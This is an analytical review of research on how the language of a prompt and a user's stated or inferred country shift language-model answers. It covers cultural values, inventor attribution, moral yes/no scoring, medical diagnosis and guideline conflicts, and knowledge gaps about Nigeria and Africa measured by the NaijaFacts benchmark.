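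Sun and Wang object that the study used only two models and 4 to 12 questions per task. They wrote 30 to 60 questions for each of four similar tasks and tested eight models on them, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5. Language had no overall effect on any task. It significantly affected GPT and Qwen on two tasks each, and ERNIE, Kimi and DeepSeek on one each. Sun and Wang conclude that the differences depend on the model and task and don't reflect a stable cultural outlook.

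Sun and Wang could not repeat the experiment exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their questions. Sun and Wang also made the models justify their answers, which may have changed the answers. In the task about explaining behavior, they told the models in both languages to respond as an "average Chinese person". This measures the effect of language when the prompt already specifies the country, which was also small in Jeripity Venkata's audit. It can't show the effect of a prompt in Chinese when nothing else points to China.

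The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) found that models that otherwise answered consistently gave language-specific answers to some questions about values but not others. Differences between languages also do not necessarily reflect their speakers' cultures. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models weighed moral considerations differently depending on the language, but the patterns only partly matched the speakers' values.

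### Who invented the radio?

Language has a clearer effect on which inventors a model mentions. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 21 inventions and discoveries for which people from more than one nation have a documented claim. They used 1,380 prompts across 12 languages. Some prompts were open, such as "Who invented the radio?", and others named two candidates. They sent each prompt five times to each of 11 models, five from China, five from the United States and one from Europe. Language models then identified the people named in each of the roughly 75,900 answers.

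The researchers matched each person to the main language of the nation that claims the invention. The table shows how often answers named six of these people.

| Person and invention | Associated language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov, radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng, printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont, airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
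| Choe Yun-ui, printing | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Antonio Meucci, telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| The Wright brothers, airplane | English | 99% | 98% |

After adjusting for answer length and other factors, Guey and colleagues found that asking in the associated language multiplied the odds of naming a person by 1.8. Someone who would otherwise appear in half of the answers would appear in about 64%.

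Few answers replaced one national hero with another. Only 4.6% presented a single person as the undisputed inventor, and only 0.8% did so for the radio, so most answers that left out Popov must have mentioned some other rival. Single-name answers were more common for insulin (23.6%), for which Frederick Banting is much better known than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. They were less common when the question named two candidates (3.1%) than when it was open (11.2%).

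The "national identity" in the study's subtitle is that of the inventors. No prompt stated where the user was from, so the experiment doesn't test how a model would treat a Russian who asks in English. The size of the language effect varied with the inventor's nation. It was weaker for people who already dominated the international record, such as the Wright brothers, and stronger for people whom their countries commemorate with holidays, banknotes or statues. But Choe Yun-ui gained 11 percentage points in Korean without any recorded commemoration, so ordinary text in the language may matter as well.

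The models answered in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the effect could arise when a model reads Russian or when it writes Russian. To separate the two, researchers would need to ask questions in Russian and request answers in English. The study also did not test the effect of nationality, which researchers could do by adding "I am from Russia" to the English question.

Popov's claim is equally strong in every language, so an English speaker who never hears of him gets a less complete answer. This resembles a model recalling a fact in one language but not in another. Guey and colleagues accept that hearing about Popov may serve a Russian user well, but they object that the answer includes no warning that it would differ in another language.

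### The same judgment with a different "yes"

Many tests of opinion ask yes-or-no questions and count the yeses. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) shows how these counts can differ between languages even when the underlying judgment is the same. The study collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, using up to 105 short moral stories in six languages.

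The worst problem came from negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" An English speaker who condemns Finn would normally answer "yes". In some other languages, "yes" can confirm the negative, meaning "Yes, it wasn't wrong." When negative questions used an adjective such as "wrong", an average of 97% of "yes" replies in English came with a judgment that the adjective applied, compared with only 21% in Chinese. A tester who counted "yes" replies could conclude that a model condemns Finn in English and excuses him in Chinese, when it condemns him in both.

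Huang and colleagues detected this by scoring each reply twice, once by its opening word and once by the whole sentence. The two scores conflicted in 31.3% of replies to negative questions and 3.3% of replies to plain ones. The whole-sentence scores were reliable. For each story, they closely matched the scores from replies with no required opening word (correlation 0.94).

Plain questions have a subtler problem, because every model preferred "no" in every language. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Was it wrong?" 60% of the time and "no" to "Was it right?" 80% of the time. Both answers condemn the act, so averaging them gives a condemnation rate of 70%, with a preference for "no" of 10 points:

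judgment = (60% + 80%) / 2 = 70%

preference for "no" = (80% − 60%) / 2 = 10 points

If the same model had no preference for "no" in another language, it would answer "yes" to "Was it wrong?" 70% of the time. A test that used only that wording would show an apparent 10-point difference of opinion between the languages, although the model's judgment was the same in both. The average preference for "no" in the experiment was about 11 points, and it varied by model and language.

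Huang and colleagues recommend scoring the whole sentence, or having the model choose between two complete statements while varying the wording and order. With the second method, a model's score for a story differed by an average of 0.10 between two languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. This was smaller than the difference of 0.15 between two models answering in the same language.

### Adapting advice to a stated culture

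One argument that models should adapt their advice to the user's country is that their default advice isn't neutral. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with national surveys and found that the models' values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. A model that ignores a Nigerian user's country may therefore give advice that suits someone in Britain. People who write "I am from India" in a question about marriage also probably want the model to consider it. The consequences of leaving a spouse, or of refusing one the family has chosen, depend on local law and on how relatives are likely to react.

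The case against adapting to a national average is that it may not describe the person asking. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, the benchmark for an Indian woman who wants to keep her job was 1.00, the most collectivist score possible. To match it, a model would have to press her as hard as it could to put her family's wishes first. Other people's views about working wives don't change what she has already said she wants.

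People within a country also differ a great deal. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The average difference in values between demographic groups within a country was 0.306, nearly as large as the 0.354 between countries. Telling models which culture to represent brought their answers closer to the survey, but the answers varied less than real people's did. The models' answers also matched adults under 45 better than older adults, and matched what people thought their community valued better than people's own values.

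Even a person's own survey answers may be a poor guide to what advice suits them. Yao and colleagues used people's answers to a general values questionnaire to predict which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants gave conformity more weight than independence on questions of law and rights, but gave independence about three times as much weight on personal life choices. Individualist career advice might therefore suit many people in countries that surveys class as collectivist.

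In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested situations where a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference, such as a guest who is expected to take off their shoes but feels uncomfortable doing so. They call enforcing a norm without regard for the individual "over-culturalizing", and following a preference without regard for the setting "over-personalizing". Compared with 200 people from five countries, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen and Llama chose the cultural norm too often, while OLMo chose the personal preference too often. So models don't always err toward individualism, at least on etiquette. The human participants agreed with each other least when judging situations in their own country, where they presumably knew the norms best.

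Some researchers who build tools for cultural adaptation accept this limit. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) presents a method that uses national survey data to adjust a model's answers, but warns that the method "must never infer a person's values from their nationality". A model can follow that rule and still take the person's country into account. It could explain the Indian woman's legal position and how other families have handled the same conflict, then help her keep the job. If she hadn't said whether she wanted to keep it, the model could ask.

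## Location as evidence in medical questions

Where a patient lives can be strong evidence of what is making them ill, even though a national average is a poor guide to one person's values. A model that gives patients with the same symptoms the same diagnosis wherever they live can be wrong because it ignored the region. The right treatment for a given diagnosis can also depend on region, since doctors in different countries follow different guidelines.

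### The same fever in two towns

Suppose a patient has a fever with shaking chills. The probability of malaria depends on how common it is locally and on how often it causes these symptoms, and Bayes' rule combines the two. The table compares two towns using invented numbers.

| Cause | Share of fevers, town A | Share of fevers, town B | How often it causes chills | Probability given chills, town A | Probability given chills, town B |
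|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 30% | 0.1% | 60% | 66.7% | 0.4% |
| Influenza | 20% | 40% | 20% | 14.8% | 56.9% |
| Other illnesses | 50% | 59.9% | 10% | 18.5% | 42.6% |

The probability of malaria in each town is:

town A: (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.27 = 66.7%

town B: (0.001 × 0.60) / (0.001 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.599 × 0.10) = 0.0006 / 0.1405 = 0.4%

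A given illness causes chills equally often in both towns, but the most likely cause of chills is malaria in town A and influenza in town B. A model that answered "influenza" in both towns would be wrong about most patients with chills in town A, so different answers for the two towns are warranted.

However, a home address can mislead. Suppose that among people in town B who have just returned from town A, malaria causes 10% of fevers, influenza 36% and other illnesses 54%. If one of them has a fever and chills, the probability of malaria is 0.06 / 0.186, or 32%, instead of 0.4%. Influenza is still slightly more likely, at 39%, but malaria can kill, so a doctor would test for it.

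Location matters less once there is decisive evidence. Suppose a blood test detects 95% of malaria cases and gives a false positive for one in 10,000 patients without malaria. For a patient with chills and a positive result, the probability of malaria is over 99.9% in town A and still about 98% in town B.

### Tropical diseases in San Francisco

Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on location in diagnosis that is now mainly of historical interest. In *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, they gave Google's Gemini Ultra 52 short cases and asked for the single most likely diagnosis. Each case described the patient's symptoms, location, risk factors, age and gender, and the researchers tested whether leaving out some of these details changed the model's answers.

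Gemini Ultra was right 46.8% of the time with the symptoms alone and 61.5% with the full description. It did best with the symptoms, location and risk factors but without age and gender. Location couldn't make up for missing symptoms. Without the more specific symptoms, such as a rash or confusion, accuracy was 44.5% even with all the other details. Seven specialists who answered the same questions also rated symptoms as the most helpful information, followed by risk factors, then location, then age and gender.

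The researchers then replaced every location with San Francisco but kept the original diagnosis as the correct answer. Accuracy generally fell, with the smallest drop when the prompt also included all the symptoms and the risk factors.

One case describes a 28-year-old man who owns domestic animals and has a fever, severe headaches, a rash, confusion and unusual daytime sleepiness. In the original version he lives in Uige, a province of Angola, and the answer is sleeping sickness, which tsetse flies spread in parts of Africa. If he lives in San Francisco and the case mentions no travel, sleeping sickness is very unlikely. A good doctor would probably suggest something else, but the test would mark that answer wrong.

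The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show bias, because the new location changed the probabilities but not the expected answer. In the invented example, a model that names malaria in town A and influenza in town B makes the best guess each time. If the tester kept "malaria" as the answer for both towns, the model's accuracy would fall from 100% in town A to zero in town B.

Gemini Ultra may still have reacted too strongly to San Francisco. To find out, researchers could have specialists diagnose the San Francisco versions and compare their answers with the model's. They could also add to the man's case description that he had returned from Uige two weeks earlier, which would keep sleeping sickness plausible and make a large drop in accuracy much harder to defend.

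Varying the patient's race or gender in the prompts made no significant difference. Translating the questions into French lowered Gemini Ultra's accuracy from 61.5% to 46.0%. This drop is more clearly a fault than the one for San Francisco, because the patients, places and diseases stayed the same.

Asiedu and colleagues warn about models that detect a user's location automatically but don't account for recent travel. If a user's internet address places them in San Francisco, the chatbot has no record that they were in Angola last week unless they say so, either unprompted or when asked.

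### Countries with conflicting guidelines

Even when the diagnosis is certain, the recommended treatment can depend on the country. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. American guidelines recommend a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for people with diabetes aged 40 to 75 whatever their risk. British guidelines recommend routinely offering one only when the risk is at least 10%. A model that follows local guidelines should recommend the drug if she is a patient in the United States but not in Britain.

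*Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 invented cases in which a patient might need a brain or spine scan and an American guideline conflicted with one from France, Britain, Canada or a European society. The guidelines disagreed about whether to scan, which type of scan to use, when to do it, or how. For a suspected stroke, for example, American protocols favor a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French practice emphasizes an early MRI.

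When the prompt named no guideline, GPT-o3, Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 each followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. When the prompts were in French, they did so in 24 to 26 cases. The preference wasn't limited to the American model, GPT-o3. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025.

The researchers never told the models where the doctor worked. The result therefore shows a default to the United States, like the one other researchers found outside medicine, rather than how models treat a doctor who says "I work in Lille." French was only a weak cue to location, and in many cases it didn't settle the answer, because the alternative guideline wasn't always French.

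The researchers then told the models which guideline to use. The models gave the right recommendation in 77% to 87% of cases for American guidelines and 30% to 37% for the others. Because the guidelines in each pair conflict, a model that always gave the American recommendation would score 100% on the American guidelines and zero on the others. Naming a foreign guideline helped, but the models still usually gave the wrong recommendation.

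These percentages don't show how often a French or British doctor would get unsuitable advice in ordinary work, because the researchers chose cases where the guidelines conflict. The percentages also measure agreement with a guideline, not benefit to the patient.

### Giving the model the local guideline

Bazerbachi and colleagues tried two remedies: turning on web search and attaching the full guideline as a PDF. The table shows how often the models followed the guideline named in the prompt.

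| Model | US, name only | Other, name only | US, web search | Other, web search | US, full text | Other, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 76.7% | 36.7% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.7% | 30.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 30.0% | 83.3% | 63.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

With the full text, overall accuracy was 95.0% for GPT-o3, 90.0% for DeepSeek and 86.7% for Mistral. The abstract describes this as "restoring accuracies above 90% across all models", but only GPT-o3 exceeded 90%.

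The large gains on foreign guidelines suggest that the models mostly failed because they didn't know or couldn't recall what those guidelines recommend. However, the researchers tested the remedies on the companies' websites and everything else through developer interfaces, so some of the improvement could come from that difference.

MedGemma 1.5, a small Google model trained on medical text and images, also had this problem. It followed the right recommendation in 50% of cases when the prompt named an American guideline and in 3.3% when the prompt named a non-American one. The researchers couldn't test either remedy on this model.

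Bergamaschi and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models and did state the patient's region. They used *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors that has separate American and international editions. They generated 731 pairs of cases from the differences between the editions, with the two versions in each pair calling for different care. Seven Gemini models scored an average of 11.1 percentage points higher on the American cases.

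Stating the region did not always lead the models to apply local medical criteria. In some international cases, they used British terms, such as 999 for the emergency number, but still applied criteria more typical of American medicine. A reader could easily mistake such an answer for local advice.

Adding the guide for the right region raised the average score on international cases by 18.9 points, to 77.0%, and cut the gap with American cases to 5.4 points. Web search raised the score by only 4.2 points. Adding the guide for the wrong region lowered the models' scores below those they achieved with no guide. A hospital that supplies guidelines therefore has to make sure they match the patient's location.

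Supplying only the relevant section of the guide may work even better. On a separate set of 3,200 American cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave acceptable recommendations 96.2% of the time with that section and 92.4% with the whole guide. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that a full guide distracts the model with instructions for other kinds of patients.

The right guide is also harder to find before the patient has a diagnosis. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five guides by title, it included the right one in 97.3% of treatment cases but only 56.1% of cases about possible diagnoses.

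Gemini models wrote the cases and graded the answers, which could favor answers from other Gemini models. The international edition also mainly reflects medicine in rich countries, so the test doesn't show how well the remedy works where the recommended scan or drug is unavailable.

### Inferring where the patient is

Doctors and patients may not think to state their country. In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (Zeng, Steinke and colleagues, 2025), researchers in Canada, Italy, Romania and Britain gave ChatGPT-4.5 the same 54 cases about bowel cancer screening. The prompts didn't name any medical society. ChatGPT answered 50.0% of the cases fully correctly in Canada, 63.0% in Italy, 40.7% in Romania and 55.6% in Britain. Using the local language made little difference, with 64.8% correct in Italian and 40.7% in Romanian.

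The standard for a correct answer differed by country, so these percentages don't show that ChatGPT gave better advice to Italians than to Romanians. Italy and Romania had no national guidelines for some of the cases, so local surgeons judged the answers. In Romania, all of the last 24 cases counted as partially correct in both languages, which suggests that the lack of guidelines affected the marks.

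The results also don't show how far ChatGPT adapted its advice to each country. Its answers were fully correct in all four countries in only 4 of the 54 cases. ChatGPT may have given everyone the same advice, which suited some countries better than others, or it may have adapted its advice badly. Scoring every answer against all four countries' standards would help distinguish these explanations. If the answers from Romania matched British guidelines as well as the answers from Britain did, the model probably wasn't adapting.

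In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) tested whether a model infers a patient's location from the language of a prompt. The prompt described a 38-year-old who had had headaches for two weeks, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots in their vision. Gemini 3.5 Flash received the prompt 30 times in each of six languages and had to recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. The table shows how often it chose the emergency room, with and without a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

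| Language | No location | Located in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 0% | 46.7% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered the rate of emergency room recommendations from 30.0% to 6.7%, and placing them in Mumbai lowered it to zero. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then gives advice that matches that country's medical customs, such as visiting a clinic first in Japan. That advice could suit a Japanese speaker in Tokyo but not one in California.

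Even when every patient's country was stated as the United States, the rates ranged from 40.0% in English to 96.7% in Chinese, so language can't have mattered only as a clue to the country. The wording of the translations may have contributed, since no doctor or independent native speaker checked them.

Wong also had no doctors assess the case, so nobody knows which rate would be right in any of these countries. The evidence comes from one case tested on one model. Wong recommends stating the patient's location in the system prompt or having the model ask for it, which is still sensible because it removes the need to guess.

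### When the patient's origin shouldn't matter

In some medical questions, a patient's background gives no reason to change the answer. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri, 2026) adds details to 150 medical exam questions to suggest that the patient is an Indigenous Canadian, a Muslim from the Middle East or a Southeast Asian. Some versions changed the patient's identity, as in "a 31-year-old Muslim man". Others changed the setting, such as by having the symptoms start during evening prayer at a mosque, and some changed both. With the original questions and a neutral control, this made 1,650 versions. A clinician confirmed that none of the changes affected the correct answer.

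GPT-5.2 answered 92.7% of the original questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to about 90.5% when only a cultural identity or only a cultural setting was added, and to 86.4% when both were. With a neutral control, a sentence about the patient arriving with a relative and showing identification, accuracy was 90.7%. A single cultural detail therefore had about the same effect as an irrelevant sentence, while the combination lowered accuracy by about four points more. The combination also added more text than the control did, which may account for some of the drop. When GPT-5.2 had to explain its answer briefly, the combination lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

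Some of the mistakes resemble a misuse of Bayes' rule. The researchers read the explanations and found that models often assumed, without support in the question, that a disease was more common in the patient's group, or made similarly unsupported assumptions about diet. The models then gave these assumptions more weight than the symptoms that should have decided the answer.

In *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) gave two small models the records of people in Bangladesh and asked them to identify who had chronic kidney disease. They kept the 156 people, 65 of them with the disease, whom both models classified correctly when the patients were described as residents of Bangladesh. They then repeated the test with 25 other countries, changing only the patient's country.

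Qwen3 8B still identified all 65 cases when the country was India, China or the United States, but it found only 51 for Afghanistan and 50 for Norway and Iceland. Mistral 7B missed only two cases, both when the country was Iceland, but it wrongly labeled 20 of the 91 healthy people as having the disease when the country was the United Arab Emirates.

As with San Francisco, the expected answers stayed the same while the country changed. Country could be legitimate evidence here too, since kidney disease is more common in some places and the prompt listed risk factors and signs, such as diabetes and anemia, instead of the laboratory measurements doctors use to diagnose it. But the changes in the models' answers look like speaker effects because they didn't follow the real rates of the disease. Qwen3 missed a significant number of cases for Tonga and Mauritius, which have relatively high rates,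 and also for Norway and Iceland, which have low ones.

Munira and Kabir kept only people whom the models had classified correctly when the prompt described them as Bangladeshi, so changing the country could create errors but not correct any. The experiment therefore can't show whether Qwen3 would be more accurate overall with Bangladesh in the prompt than with Norway.

A model could pass tests like these by ignoring everything the researchers add. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues checked for this when they studied how urgently models rated children's emergencies, in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026). They varied details such as race, language and insurance, but not country. A version of Qwen2.5 that they had trained further on triage cases changed its rating for 5.4% of children when the prompt mentioned the need for an interpreter.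 It gave a more urgent rating every time they added that the child was having a seizure.

A test of region could include the same kind of check by adding a recent trip to Uige to a question about a patient with a fever. This would complement the exam questions, where a patient's origin should change nothing. If a model's answers never include sleeping sickness after the trip is added, the model is failing to use relevant evidence.

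## Missing knowledge about a country: the NaijaFacts benchmark

A model can't use a patient's location as evidence if it has learned little about the diseases there. Missing knowledge also limits its answers to other questions about a place, and people often ask about the country they live in. A model can therefore give worse answers to users in some countries even if it treats every user alike.

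In an invented example, a model answers 90% of general questions correctly, 50% of questions about British statistics and 20% of questions about Nigerian statistics, whoever asks. A user in Britain and a user in Nigeria each ask ten general questions and ten about their own country's statistics. On average, the British user gets 14 right answers and the Nigerian user gets 11. If they swapped questions, they would also swap scores, so the whole gap is a knowledge effect, not a speaker effect.

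If the Nigerian user writes in Yorùbá, the language itself may lower accuracy further. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to measure the two effects separately.

### Fifteen versions of each question

Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. Most ask for a figure about population or health, such as the average number of children per woman. A few are about the statistical system, such as what NPC stands for (the National Population Commission).

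Each question also has a British and an American version, with answers from those countries' official statistics. Five languages and three countries make 15 versions of each question, or 1,500 prompts per model. The researchers tested six large models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5) and two small ones adapted to African languages (N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1). The models had to reply with only the answer, and Claude Opus 5 graded the replies. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight models.

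| Language of the question | About the UK | About the US | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2% | 50.2% | 20.1% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.9% | 44.2% | 17.5% |
| Hausa | 35.2% | 35.1% | 15.1% |
| Igbo | 34.2% | 33.5% | 13.2% |
| Yorùbá | 27.5% | 26.6% | 11.2% |

Differences across a row come from the country, because the language stays the same, and differences down a column come from the language. In English, accuracy was about 30 points lower for Nigeria than for the UK and the US. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 9 points for Nigeria, 22 for the UK and 24 for the US.

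Afolabi and colleagues compare the 30-point drop with the 9-point drop and conclude that the knowledge effect dominates. But the 9-point drop comes from questions that the models mostly got wrong in English too, so scores had little room to fall. A fairer comparison starts from English questions about the UK. Switching only the country lowers the score by 29 points, switching only the language to Yorùbá lowers it by 22, and switching both lowers it by 38. The knowledge effect is still larger than the language effect, but not three times as large.

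Asking in Yorùbá instead of English cut the models' accuracy by a similar proportion for every country: 44% for Nigeria, 44% for the UK and 47% for the US. So Yorùbá gave the models no particular advantage or disadvantage on Nigerian facts.

These averages combine very different models. On the British and American questions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 scored between 6 points lower and 3 points higher in the four Nigerian languages than in English. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost 28 to 32 points, about two thirds of their English scores. In English, the three strongest models answered 66% to 79% of the British and American questions correctly but only 28% or 29% of the Nigerian ones. For users of those three models, missing knowledge about Nigeria is a much bigger problem than the language of the question.

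### Answering a Yorùbá question in English

A model might have learned a figure but be unable to express it in Yorùbá. To test this, the researchers repeated the Nigerian questions in the four Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and 0.5 for Pidgin, and fell by 0.2 for Igbo and 0.9 for Hausa. Writing the answer in these languages was therefore not the main difficulty, as might be expected when most answers are numbers.

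Afolabi and colleagues go further and conclude that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá doesn't know the fact. Their table contradicts this, since the models answered 20.1% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English and only 11.2% in Yorùbá. One question was about the age range of the women interviewed in a 2024 survey. All eight models got it right in English, but only four did in Yorùbá. The other four either misunderstood the Yorùbá question or understood it but failed to recall the answer. Having the models translate the question into English first would help show which.

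Even a wrong answer in English doesn't prove that a model never learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, to see whether it could supply the rest. They also asked ordinary questions about the fact without the passage.

With the passage, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts. Without it, and without reasoning before they answered, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and could recall 63.3% of those it had stored. For the most visited pages, it had stored 99.5% and could recall 84.6% of those. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that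 they couldn't recall directly.

Developers are likely to favor Wikipedia in training, so models may have stored far fewer figures from Nigerian survey reports. The same method could check this by giving a model the text that leads up to each figure. Until then, the 30-point gap in *NaijaFacts* may include both facts the models never learned and facts they learned but couldn't recall.

### Where the model was built

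The three American models showed no consistent home advantage. Their scores on the American questions were 1 point higher, 8 points lower and 7 points higher than their scores on the British ones. They did beat the French and Chinese models on Nigeria, with an average of 28.3% in English against 17.0% and 16.5%, but they were also ahead on the UK and the US, which suggests that they were more capable overall. The test has no questions about France or China, so it can't show whether Mistral or Qwen knows more about its own country.

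Afolabi and colleagues also argue that a country's prominence online can't explain the Nigerian gap, because models scored about the same on the UK as on the far more prominent US. This follows only if more text always helps. There may be more than enough text about both the UK and the US for a model to learn these figures, but too little about Nigeria.

N-ATLaS still lacked most of the facts about Nigeria after training on about 200,000 example instructions in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. It scored 15% on the Nigeria questions in English and between 6% and 12% in the Nigerian languages. Comparing it with the leading models doesn't show what the extra training achieved, because they are much larger, and the researchers did not test the Llama 3 model it was built from.

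### Eighty-one questions from one survey

The answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions come from a single national health survey. Its final report, the DHS Program's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2024* (2025), came out in October 2025. A shorter report with the main figures, the DHS Program's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2023-24* (2024), came out a year earlier. A model that finished training before the shorter report came out could not have learned the figures, however much Nigerian text it was trained on.

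Afolabi and colleagues reject recency as the explanation because the models did about as badly on Nigeria's 2006 census (9.2% correct) as on the 2024 survey (8.6%). But only three questions draw on the 2006 census, too few to rule out an effect of recency. Across eight models and five languages, those questions produced 120 answers, of which 11 were correct.

The British and American answers may also be easier to guess. Eight of the British questions and nine of the American ones use international data on water and sanitation. Access to basic services is almost universal in both countries, so a model could often get close by guessing a figure near 100%. Even if all of those answers were lucky guesses, they would account for only 8 or 9 of the 30 points.

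The Nigerian average also depends on a few easier questions. The models were right 59.8% of the time on 11 questions about the statistical system, such as what an abbreviation means, and these accounted for about 43% of correct answers about Nigeria. The models were right less than 10% of the time on figures from the 2024 survey.

Claude Opus 5 was both one of the models tested and the grader, and no person or second model checked its grades. Its score of 28% on Nigeria in English was the same as GPT-5.6's and one point below Grok 4.6's, so there is no obvious sign that it favored itself. A more important limitation for users is that refusals counted as wrong answers, so "I don't know" scored the same as a false fertility rate, even though it is a much better reply. The prompts never said where the user was from, so the results can't show whether a Nigerian and a Briton would get different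 answers to the same question.

### All 54 African countries

To see whether Nigeria was unusual, the researchers wrote between 118 and 125 English questions about each of the 54 African countries and tested Claude Opus 5 on them. It correctly answered 95.8% of the questions about culture and 97.7% of those about politics, but only 26.0% of those about statistics. The culture and politics questions cover well-known facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, so the model would appear to know Africa very well if it were tested only on those.

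Overall accuracy was only 40.1%, mainly because four fifths of the questions were about statistics. Accuracy by country ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%. Each country's score has a margin of error of almost nine points, so the order of the countries in the middle means little. But the difference between Guinea (52.8%) and the much richer Seychelles (29.4%) is too large to be chance, so the results don't simply follow national wealth.

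Models may also do poorly on numerical questions about any country. Afolabi and colleagues cite LocalBench, a test about American counties, in which accuracy was 56.8% on narrative questions and less than 15.5% on numerical ones. The 54-country test has no matching questions about Britain or the United States, so we can't tell from it how much of the difficulty is specific to Africa. The original *NaijaFacts* questions are better evidence of a gap between countries because they were the same for all three countries.

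The researchers suspect the data's format is the problem. Official figures are public, but they are mostly in PDF tables, while models learn mainly from ordinary prose. If so, letting a model look up the tables should help more than training it on more text. They haven't tested this, although supplying the local guideline worked well in the medical studies.

### Everyday culture and home languages

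In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) concluded that language was the larger problem. Native speakers in 12 African countries wrote roughly 7,500 questions about local culture. Each question has a picture and is written in both English and one of 15 African languages. The researchers also used two control tests that need little knowledge of Africa, one made up of general exam questions and the other on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how many points each model lost when the questions were in African languages instead of English.

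| Model | Score on culture in English | Loss on culture | Loss on exam questions | Loss on sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7% | 2.4 | 10.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2% | 13.7 | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 51.5% | 11.2 | 17.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 49.8% | 18.5 | 37.7 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 50.7% | 19.7 | 31.1 | 29.0 |

Tonja and colleagues treat the losses on culture as gaps in cultural knowledge and the larger losses on the control tests as gaps in language. But every loss in the table comes from switching languages, so all of them are language effects. Measuring gaps in cultural knowledge would require similar questions about other parts of the world, like those *NaijaFacts* has about the UK and the US.

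Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the kind of fact being tested. They think web text describes everyday culture well, so models know these facts and mostly have trouble with the language. But they think web text contains little of the official record, so models fail on those questions even in English. Claude's scores of 96% on African culture and 26% on statistics fit this explanation.

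The scores in *Afri-MCQA* fit less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in English fell from 78.7% to about 38% when the researchers removed the four answer choices from each question. The model may have failed to recognize what was in the pictures or may not have known the answers. Either way, a model that knows a country's capital and landmarks may not know its everyday customs.

A study of better-known facts found that models can answer questions about a country more accurately in that country's own language. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked 14 open models about 800 questions in each of 13 languages. The questions asked which country a city, artist, festival or other subject came from. All 14 models made fewer errors when the answer was the country associated with the language of the question. Llama 3 70B had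 an error rate of 2.4% on those questions and 9.9% on the others. For Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 10.0% and 45.8%.

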